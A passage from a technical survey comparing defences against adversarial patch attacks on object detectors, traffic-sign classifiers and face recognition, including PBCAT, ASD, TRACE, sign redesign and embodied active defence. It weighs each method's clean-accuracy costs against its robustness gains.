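On clean photographs, PBCAT scored 95.4% AP and the undefended detector 96.2%. By the break-even formula, PBCAT outperforms the undefended detector overall once about 2% of images contain an adversarial patch, and outperforms SAC once about 4% do. These thresholds are only rough, because the formula is meant for shares of images and AP is not one.

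However, the two detectors differ in more than their exposure to attacks. PBCAT started from a ResNet-50 backbone (the part that extracts features) that other researchers had already trained adversarially on ImageNet. It then followed AdvOD's 48-epoch training recipe, while the undefended detector had standard training. AdvOD is therefore the better baseline for the effect of adding patches, and PBCAT's clean accuracy was 0.5 points lower than AdvOD's. Measuring the full loss of clean accuracy would require an ordinary detector trained with the same 48-epoch recipe.

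On clean rendered images, PBCAT scored 92.5%, 6.1 points higher than the undefended detector. But AdvOD also scored 92.5%, so the gain did not come from the patches. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rise, from 88.5% to 93.7%, for a figure in randomly patterned clothes. Adversarial training may make a detector less sensitive to the unnatural textures of rendered figures, which could explain why the improvement did not carry over to the INRIA photographs.

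The people in the INRIA photographs are also easy to detect, with AP around 96%, and a detector could get much worse at recognizing bicycles or distant cups without lowering that score. On the full set of 80 COCO classes, Li and colleagues report AP50 only under a patch attack, where it was 18.4% without a defence, 30.7% for AdvOD and 37.8% for PBCAT. They don't report AP50 on clean images, so how much clean accuracy PBCAT loses on the task it was trained for is unknown.

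A related result suggests that the loss of clean accuracy could be larger than tests on photographs of people show. The spectral-decomposition study found no loss on clean INRIA photographs for its defence, which adds image processing to an adversarially trained AdvOD detector. On COCO, with a stricter measure that averages AP over several overlap thresholds, the score fell from 37.4% to 34.9%. The study does not name the detector that scored 37.4%. If it was the undefended one, the 2.5-point drop includes the effect of adversarial training. If it was AdvOD, the drop comes from the image processing alone.

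The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the type of detector. In the same study, a YOLOv8 trained against small perturbations reached a clean AP of only 66.3% on the INRIA photographs, compared with 96.0% for Faster R-CNN and 93.9% for FCOS. This YOLOv8 used a ResNet-50 backbone because the trade-off was severe with its usual one. Li and colleagues left YOLO detectors out of their experiments because no adversarially trained backbones were available for them. PBCAT's small loss of clean accuracy may therefore depend on a good robust backbone.

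Li and colleagues write that PBCAT slightly reduced clean accuracy and call it "an open question" whether physical robustness involves an inherent trade-off. Their results cannot answer that question, but a half-point drop in clean accuracy in detecting people gives little reason to think that the data make a trade-off unavoidable.

### Blurring suspicious areas before a robust detector

Erasure and adversarial training can also work together. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* presents a defence called ASD, which uses a wavelet transform to separate an image into fine and coarse detail while recording where each detail occurs. ASD blurs the image wherever the detail is unusually strong at one of up to three scales, then passes the result to the AdvOD detector.

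ASD runs the detector on the original image and three blurred versions, then merges the boxes. A person detected in the original therefore usually stays in the results even if blurring hides them, which helps explain why adding ASD to AdvOD did not lower AP on clean photographs (96.1%, compared with 96.0% for AdvOD alone). Under adaptive attacks, AdvOD with ASD scored 88.0% against AdvPatch, 70.1% against AdvTexture and 54.6% against AdvCaT. The first two figures are about 10 points higher than PBCAT's, and the third is slightly lower.

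Neither part does as well alone. AdvOD scored 55.5% against AdvPatch in this study. ASD with an ordinary detector scored 58.8% when the attacker used only a narrow range of greys, which made the detail too faint for ASD to detect. The robust detector resisted such faint patterns well, so against both together the attacker needed stronger ones, which ASD could find and blur.

The theoretical argument for this division of labour has a gap. The study proves that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet detail at level i changes by at most 2ⁱε. It then infers the converse, that an attacker who keeps the detail weak must be making small pixel changes. This doesn't follow, because a large area of uniform colour has no detail inside it, however different the colour is from the original. Broad, smooth patterns could therefore escape the blurring and still be too strong for a detector trained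 on faint noise.

One of the study's adaptive attacks searched for patterns with little detail, and AP remained at 88.0% under AdvPatch. This is some evidence that harmful smooth patterns are hard to find, although the search used only one balance between fooling the detector and avoiding detail. The next experiment could replace the AdvOD detector with PBCAT's, which already resists stronger patterns.

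### Clean costs in other detector training

Other recent training methods differ widely in how much they reduce accuracy on clean images. The table lists their AP on clean COCO images, with PBCAT's result on INRIA for comparison. "ImageAT" is a conventional form of patch training that *TRACE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used as a baseline.

| Training | Detector | Objects and measure | Undefended (%) | Defended (%) | Clean cost (points) |
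|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBCAT | Faster R-CNN | people, AP50 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 0.8 |
| Higher-order patches | YOLOv10 | people, AP averaged over overlap thresholds | 59 | 58 | 1 |
| IPG | YOLOv5 | 80 classes, AP50 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 0.3 |
| ImageAT | YOLOv5 | 80 classes, AP50 | 65.8 | 53.8 | 12.0 |
| TRACE | YOLOv5 | 80 classes, AP50 | 65.8 | 53.8 | 12.0 |
| ImageAT | YOLOv8 | 80 classes, AP50 | 68.1 | 54.0 | 14.1 |
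| TRACE | YOLOv8 | 80 classes, AP50 | 68.1 | 58.0 | 10.1 |

The higher-order method reduced accuracy only slightly, but it gave limited protection. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a patch, optimized a new patch against the trained detector, and repeated this for up to five rounds. Training on all the earlier patches as well as the latest ones worked better than training on the latest alone, which left detectors more vulnerable to the earlier patches again. But new patches optimized against the latest detector still worked. Training restored only part of the AP lost to the patches, even when the loss was measured relative to plain grey squares of the same size.

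Bayer and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours to optimize each patch, so they could use only one or three new patches per round. PBCAT instead updates its attack at every training step. IPG, which uses ready-made patches, also gained little against newly optimized ones. Its AP averaged over overlap thresholds was 30.0%, compared with 26.3% for the undefended detector. This gain of less than 4 points makes its small loss on clean images, 0.3 points, less impressive.

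TRACE is designed to make patch training carry over to new patches. It measures how a patch changes the features that the detector's backbone extracts from an image. One network then learns to generate similar changes that make the detector miss objects, while a second learns to repair the damaged features so that they support correct detection. TRACE projects what the second network has learned back onto the training images and fine-tunes the detector on them. Lee and colleagues report that the resulting detectors resist new patches better than ImageAT's do. In one example from a mock unstaffed shop, the TRACE detector still found a snack that a patch hid from both the undefended detector and ImageAT's.

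Lee and colleagues' figures don't establish their claim that training on adversarial examples inevitably involves a trade-off with clean accuracy. On YOLOv5, TRACE was more robust than ImageAT and had the same clean AP. On YOLOv8, TRACE had both higher clean AP and greater robustness. IPG, from the same research group, started with a YOLOv5 of the same clean AP and lost almost none of it, although its patches came from the same generator that TRACE uses.

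The training data may account for much of the difference. IPG kept half of its training images clean, while TRACE fine-tunes an already trained detector on only 10% of the usual data. Fine-tuning on so few images could reduce clean AP even if none contained patches. Lee and colleagues compared their detectors with one that had no further training, so the drop of 10 to 14 points includes any loss from fine-tuning as well as the loss from robustness. Fine-tuning the undefended detector on the same images without patches would show how much of the drop comes from fine-tuning alone.

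## Redesigning the signs or moving the camera

PBCAT and similar training methods can't add evidence that an image lacks. Two other proposals change the images the model receives. Shua and colleagues redesigned traffic signs, and networks trained to resist sticker attacks were then more accurate on both clean and attacked signs. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) moved the camera and combined several views, which protected face recognition against adversarial glasses without lowering clean accuracy. Most of the evidence for both ideas comes from simulated images.

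### Optimizing the sign standard

Traffic signs follow official standards, so an authority can change what every sign of a given type looks like. Shua and colleagues describe a standard S as a list of designs. The design sᵢ for sign type i specifies an outer shape, a pictogram (the symbol inside) and the pictogram's colour. Let I(sᵢ) be the pictures that cameras take of such signs in all kinds of light and weather, and let yᵢ be their correct label. The aim is to find the standard and the network F that work best together under attack:

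$$\min_{S,\,F}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_i\in S,\;x\in I(s_i)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the same as in Mądry and colleagues' formula for adversarial training, but here the signs can change as well as the network, within limits. For example, the outer shapes stayed fixed because drivers know that a triangle means a warning.

Making and photographing thousands of trial signs would take too long, so the researchers simulated them. They used three round prohibition signs, such as "no overtaking", and four triangular warnings, such as "children". They pasted the pictograms into 14 sign scenes cut from photographs of Austrian highways, then added random blur, noise and darkness to produce 22,050 images.

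Pictograms can't change in small steps, so the method chooses them greedily, one sign at a time. For each of the seven signs, the researchers collected five alternative drawings from the internet, trained networks adversarially with each, and kept the drawing that gave the highest robust accuracy on validation images. This meant testing 35 alternatives instead of all 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. Because results varied between runs, they trained five networks per alternative, or 175 in all. If each took the 8.17 hours they report for training against stickers, the search used about 1,430 hours of GPU time.

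Colours can change gradually, so the method adjusts them by gradient steps. Each round works as follows:

1. Create training images with the current colours.
2. Train the network on attacked versions of a quarter of them.
3. Attack the images of one sign type and compute how the loss depends on that pictogram's colour.
4. Move the colour slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

If c_y holds the red, green and blue values for sign y, each between 0 and 1, the last step is

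$$c_y \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(c_y-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{c_y}L(F(x+\delta),\,y)\big),\;0,\;1\Big)$$

With α = 0.01 and 400 rounds, each sign's colour gets about 57 adjustments. The network has to keep training while the colours change, because a finished network is most robust on the colours it learned from. Changing the colours after training would therefore not help.

### Accuracy on the redesigned signs

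All networks in the table had DOA training against adversarial rectangles and faced the four-sticker attack described earlier.

| Network | Signs | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under stickers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | existing | 95.81 | 67.53 |
| ResNet-18 | redesigned | 97.11 | 83.86 |
| MobileNet | existing | 92.50 | 45.28 |
| MobileNet | redesigned | 95.58 | 69.86 |

The figures for redesigned signs come from the best of ten runs, chosen by robust accuracy on validation images, so they may be slightly high. Networks trained from scratch on the finished designs scored within 1.66 points of these figures, which suggests that the improvement comes from the signs and not from chance in training one network.

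An ordinary ResNet-18 had 93.31% clean accuracy on the existing signs, so the redesign and DOA together raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points. This comparison is useful to a road authority deciding whether to change its signs. But it doesn't show that DOA avoids the trade-off on the new signs, because an ordinary network would probably classify them more accurately too. Shua and colleagues don't report that network's accuracy, but if it were 99%, DOA would lower clean accuracy by about 2 points.

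They also optimized a second set of signs against small perturbations of up to 8/255. On the existing signs, adversarial training had lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 87.84%, with 49.25% robust accuracy. On the new signs, it reached 93.47% clean accuracy, about the same as ordinary training on the existing signs, and 74.43% robust accuracy. However, a real sign can have only one design, and the researchers leave finding one that resists both attacks to future work.

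To check that people could still read the signs, the researchers showed 108 participants a legend explaining the symbols, then 14 simulated images each. Each participant saw only one of the three sets of signs. Mean accuracy was 0.94 for the existing signs and 0.93 for those designed against stickers (p = 0.11). A drop of more than about 5 points seems unlikely, though the result doesn't prove that the two sets are equally readable. The signs designed against small perturbations scored 0.90, which was significantly lower. Participants answered without the time pressure of driving. The researchers suggest that later designs should also suit people with colour blindness.

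### Why clean and robust accuracy can rise together

The proofs of a trade-off apply to a fixed distribution of images, and redesigning the signs changes that distribution. If the new signs look less alike, a network can tell clean signs apart more easily, and an attacker has to change more of a sign to imitate another one.

In the earlier example, a single patch could turn a "30" sign into an "80" sign, or the reverse. Suppose both digits of "30" are green and both digits of "80" are blue. An attacker who pastes a blue 8 over the 3 leaves a green 0 behind. No single patch can now turn one genuine sign into the other, so robustness on one no longer forces errors on clean pictures of the other.

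Robust accuracy still couldn't exceed 50% if the two signs were equally common, because a blue 8 followed by a green 0 could be an attacked "30" or an attacked "80". To remove this limit as well, the designer would need to put evidence in more places than two patches can cover.

The experiments only partly support this explanation. Colours contributed more to robustness than pictograms did, and the optimized colours lay near the extremes of the colour range, where colours differ most. But when the researchers assigned seven such colours to the signs at random, robust accuracy was lower than with new pictograms in their usual colours, so distance between colours is not enough. This may be because signs with similar pictograms need the most different colours, or because some colours, such as yellow, stand out poorly against a white background.

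### Coloured backgrounds in RED

Yang (2024), in *RED*, spreads the evidence over the whole sign by replacing its background with a grid of coloured squares. The name stands for Robust Environmental Design. Let X_α be a picture of a sign with background colours α, and let gⱼ blank out everything except one small region of it. RED chooses the colours and trains the classifier f so that each region is enough to identify the sign:

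$$\min_{\alpha,\,f}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j} L\big(f(g_j(X_{\alpha_{y_i}})),\,y_i\big)$$

The formula doesn't include an attack, so RED needs no adversarial training. At test time, the network classifies several partial views and returns the most common label, much as in Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing.

Yang measured how much of a picture the network needs to classify a sign. The table gives accuracy in percent on LISA, a dataset with 16 kinds of American signs, and GTSRB, a dataset of German signs.

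| Share of picture visible | LISA, existing | LISA, 3 × 3 grid | GTSRB, existing | GTSRB, 3 × 3 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50 | 96 | 48 | 61 |
| 20% | 65 | 99 | 71 | 98 |
| 26% | 78 | 99 | 84 | 99 |
| 40% | 91 | 99 | 95 | 99 |

These figures support the explanation more directly than robust accuracy does, because they show that small parts of the redesigned signs carry far more information. A finer grid of 10 × 10 squares helped less when little of the sign was visible, perhaps because the squares blur together at low resolution.

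The redesign also eliminated the loss of clean accuracy from voting. On existing LISA signs, an ordinary network that used the whole picture had 99% clean accuracy, while voting on partial views had 82%. With redesigned signs, voting reached 99%. The redesign also raised voting's accuracy from 75% to 99% under a patch covering 10% of the picture, and from 63% to 95% under a 30% patch. For German signs, it is unclear how much clean accuracy voting loses on the existing designs, because Yang's tables list both 84% and 96% for it.

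Yang also tested RED physically, printing eight redesigned signs, including stop signs and speed limits, on 16-by-18-inch boards and taking about 50 photographs of each in different places, weather and light. Accuracy was 97–99% with patches covering 10% of the picture and 93–99% with patches covering 30%. Yang tested only four sign types from each dataset and did not test whether drivers can read a speed limit on a multicoloured grid.

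The attacks may have been weak. On existing LISA signs, voting was 88% accurate under the sticker attack but only 82% accurate on clean signs. A strong attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. One attack did target the voting with several small patches, and RED still scored 98–99% on LISA when the patches covered 10% of the image.

Voting doesn't give these results the guarantee that derandomized smoothing provides. Suppose each view is a square showing at least 13% of the picture, which makes it at least 36% as wide as the picture. A centred square patch covering 10% of the picture leaves a margin of only 34% of the picture's width on each side, which is too narrow to hold a view. Every view therefore contains part of the patch, and an attacker could in principle influence every vote.

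### Replacing signs that are already on the road

Shua and colleagues stress that their method isn't ready for use. They redesigned seven signs, while the German benchmark alone has 43, and each additional sign must differ from all the others. None of the seven is a speed-limit sign, a category for which existing networks with ordinary training got no certificates. The researchers also suggest applying the method to licence plates, because economic and policy constraints may be weaker there.

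Replacing installed signs would also take time. During the changeover, a classifier would have to recognize both designs, and the old signs would remain as easy to attack as before. Retraining needs no new signs and can help immediately. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that retrained networks correctly classified the real speed-limit sign with two paper bars in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 for undefended networks. An attack designed against the retrained networks might fool them more often.

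The sticker attack on the seven redesigned signs used full access to the network, so those results already allow for an attacker who knows the new designs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes images that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a car's software recognizes as a particular traffic sign. The attack also worked on two commercial systems. An attacker could put such an image on a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign, so protecting the real signs would not prevent this attack.

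### A camera that chooses its next view

Embodied Active Defense (EAD) leaves the object alone and looks at it again from elsewhere. It consists of two models. The perception model f combines the current view oₜ with a running summary of the earlier views, called the belief bₜ₋₁, and produces an answer ŷₜ and an updated belief. The policy model π then uses the belief to choose the next camera movement aₜ:

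$$(\hat{y}_t,\,b_t)=f(o_t,\,b_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(b_t)$$

For face recognition, an existing network extracts features from each view, and a transformer merges them. The system takes up to four views and can shift its viewpoint by about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down.

Wu, Yang and colleagues trained EAD in a simulation that turns a photograph of a face into a 3D model and renders it from different angles. The rendering is differentiable, so they can compute how a slightly different camera movement would have changed the prediction error. They first trained the perception model alone on views from random movements, because an untrained perception model gives the policy model useless feedback. They then trained both together to minimize that error.

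During training, 40% of the data contained patches of random noise instead of adversarial ones. Rao and colleagues got almost no protection from training with similar patches on CIFAR-10, so the noise probably doesn't explain most of EAD's robustness. The ablation results below also suggest this.

### What a second view can restore

The benefit of another view is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the label y. In information theory, this is

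$$I(o_t;\,y\mid b_{t-1})=H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},\,o_t)$$

where H measures uncertainty. The quantity can't be negative, so for an ideal observer another view never hurts on average. Wu, Yang and colleagues show that, with a suitable loss and unlimited data and model capacity, the trained policy would always choose the view that reduces uncertainty most. A real network has no such guarantee, because an attacked view can still mislead it.

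Adversarial glasses sit slightly in front of the face, so they cover different parts of it when seen from the side. The camera also sees more of the profile from there. The attacker has to find one pattern that works from different angles, which is harder than fooling a single view.

Moving the camera cannot reveal what a sticker covers on a flat sign. If a sticker covers the 3 on a "30" sign, the digit is hidden from every direction. Moving the camera may still weaken the sticker's effect on the network, but only a redesign can put the missing information elsewhere on the sign.

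Tests with printed attacks confirm that their effect varies with distance. Zheng and colleagues photographed people with printed patches and found that a detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test car approached a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the car's object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model that outlines objects pixel by pixel still found it, so disagreement between two models can reveal an attack from a single view.

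### Faces, extra views and clean accuracy

In the face test, the system decides whether two pictures show the same person. The researchers measured clean accuracy on 2,000 pairs and tested attacks on 100, using adversarial glasses that covered 8% of the image. An attack counts as successful in the table if the system accepts the wearer as someone else.

| System | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success, pattern made for one view (%) | Attack success, pattern made for many views (%) |
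|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, one view | 88.9 | 100 | 98 |
| Undefended, random extra views | 90.4 | 4.2 | 76.8 |
| Perception model, random movement | 90.2 | 18.1 | 30.8 |
| Perception and policy models | 89.9 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| Full EAD, with noise patches in training | 90.5 | 4.1 | 7.2 |

EAD's robustness did not measurably reduce clean accuracy when compared with an undefended network that also had extra views. EAD's clean accuracy was 0.07 points higher, which is within random variation. Wu, Yang and colleagues present EAD's gain in clean accuracy as a step towards reconciling robustness and accuracy, but the undefended network gained just as much from random extra views.

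As the two attack columns show, random extra views almost defeat a pattern made for one view, but a pattern made for many views still succeeds against them 76.8% of the time, so movement alone is not enough. Learning to combine the views reduces this to 30.8%, and learning where to look reduces it to 11.3%. Noise patches account for only the last 4 points of the reduction.

EAD also did much better than DOA, whose clean accuracy was only 79.55% in this test. That comparison is less informative because DOA's training attack took ten steps of 2/255, so it could move a patch's colours by at most 20/255 from their starting values, far less than the test attacks allowed.

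The gain was smaller in object detection. On 360 simulated street scenes with patches on billboards, EAD left a Mask R-CNN detector's clean mean AP unchanged at 46.6%. Under one attack, it raised AP from 30.6% to 39.4%, still about 7 points below the clean score.

### Planning up to 16 views

EAD looks only one step ahead and often returns to viewpoints it has already tried. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, developed a successor, REIN-EAD, that plans up to 16 views by reinforcement learning. The policy model tries movements and receives a reward when they reduce the perception model's loss:

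$$r_t=L(\hat{y}_{t-1},\,y)-\gamma L(\hat{y}_t,\,y)$$

Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted rewards are added up, the intermediate losses cancel, leaving the first loss minus the discounted last one. The policy can therefore accept an uninformative view now if it leads to a better answer later. This method also works in simulators that aren't differentiable. For training, the researchers replaced the noise with adversarial patches they made in advance.

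REIN-EAD's clean accuracy on faces was 89.0%, slightly higher than the undefended network's with one view but 1.4 points lower than that network's with random extra views. Attacks using a pattern made for many views succeeded against REIN-EAD 7.4% of the time, about the same as against EAD. By the break-even formula, REIN-EAD is better than random extra views once roughly 2% of faces carry such a pattern.

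In vehicle detection tests in the driving simulator CARLA, REIN-EAD raised clean AP from 81.0% to 83.2%. Under one attack, with a patch on the side of a car covering 25% of its bounding box, it raised AP from 28.5% to 82.8%. The second gain is probably an overestimate, because the attackers designed the patches to fool only the detector, not the whole moving system. The tests also did not compare REIN-EAD with random extra views, and extra views alone may explain the rise in clean AP.

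On scanned everyday objects, clean accuracy rose from 88.2% to 88.9%, but robustness depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Ordinary attacks with access to the recognition network succeeded at most 4.3% of the time, while attacks that took the defence into account succeeded 29.0% of the time. That was still the lowest rate among the tested defences, compared with 59.8% for DOA.

### Attackers, time and motion

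An attacker who knows about the moving camera can target either model or both. Wu, Yang and colleagues tried corrupting EAD's belief, making the policy keep the camera still, following gradients through all four steps, and optimizing a pattern against random camera movements. The last attack hid the wearer's identity most often, at 22.1%, compared with only 15.8% for the attack through all four steps.

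An attack with more information did worse, which is suspicious. The researchers suggest that the gradients vanished or exploded over the four steps. If so, the attack failed for technical reasons, and a better one might lower EAD's robust accuracy further. For REIN-EAD, they couldn't run the full attack on 16 views because it needed too much memory. REIN-EAD's worst result against the remaining attacks was 14.4%, compared with 22.1% for EAD, but with only 100 pairs, the improvement could be due to chance.

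In one respect, the face tests were harder than real use. Yang, Wu and colleagues limited the viewpoints so that the system couldn't turn far enough to put the patch out of sight, which would be a useful defense in practice.

EAD needs only modest computation, taking 11.5 milliseconds per face compared with 8.1 for a network with DOA training. But a simulated camera moves instantly. Changing the view in practice takes a motor and time, or a person willing to turn their head. A fixed surveillance camera can't change its viewpoint.

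A car gets new views as it drives, but it can't circle a parked van to see the other side, and it may have little time to collect views. At 50 km/h, it covers the last 20 metres to a stop sign in about 1.4 seconds. Most of its views also differ more in distance than in angle, so results from a camera that moves up to 90 degrees around an object may not apply to cars.

Moving the camera is a more natural fit for robots that handle objects, because they have to move anyway. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a robot controller that turns camera images into movements. It alters small parts of the image and tracks how the controller's attention changes, which helps it locate and treat a patch. It then rechecks the repair as the robot's movements change the scene. On one set of manipulation tasks under attack, it raised the success rate from 0% to 70.0% without retraining the controller.
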